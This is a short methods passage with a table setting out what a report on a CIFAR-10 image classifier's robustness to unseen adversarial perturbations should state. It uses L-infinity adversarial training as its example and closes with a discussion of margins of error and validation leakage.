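The table lists what a report on nearby perturbations should contain. Its example is the CIFAR-10 model with ordinary L∞ adversarial training from Dai and colleagues' 2025 paper.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trained perturbations | Norm or type, budget, clean accuracy | L∞, 8/255; 85.93% on clean images |
| Known exposure | Pretraining, augmentations, and any test used for tuning | L2: partly familiar, because the L2 and L∞ balls overlap. Warps and colour attacks: none in adversarial training |
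| Attack checks | Results of the checks on attack strength, and any defence that could hide gradients | Ordinary adversarial training, with no purifier or detector. One strength per attack, so no accuracy curve to inspect |
| Shifts and strengths | Every new perturbation and its budget, chosen in advance | L2 at 0.5; StAdv and ReColor at one strength each |
| Per-attack results | Accuracy and margin for each attack, with a reference model where possible | L∞ 51.44%, L2 59.48%, ReColor 62.48%, StAdv 14.87%. A model fine-tuned on StAdv reached 54.5% on it |
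| Worst case | Share of images that survive every attack | 11.9% |
| Permitted claim | A sentence that names the perturbations | "Keeps about half its answers correct under L∞ noise up to 8/255, and more under the L2 and colour attacks tested, but at most 15% under small warps" |

On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the 14.87% StAdv accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 points, so chance can't explain the low score. The difficulty of the attack can't explain it either, because the fine-tuned model scores 54.5%. A stronger attack could only lower the 14.87%, so the missing accuracy curve doesn't weaken the conclusion about warps. The missing curve matters more for the L2 and ReColor figures, which a weak attack could have made too high.

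The "known exposure" row would need more care for the same paper's model with an extra loss term, which scores 34.78% under StAdv. If its developers chose the term's weight using StAdv results, that figure is a validation score, and the model still needs testing on a warp they didn't use.
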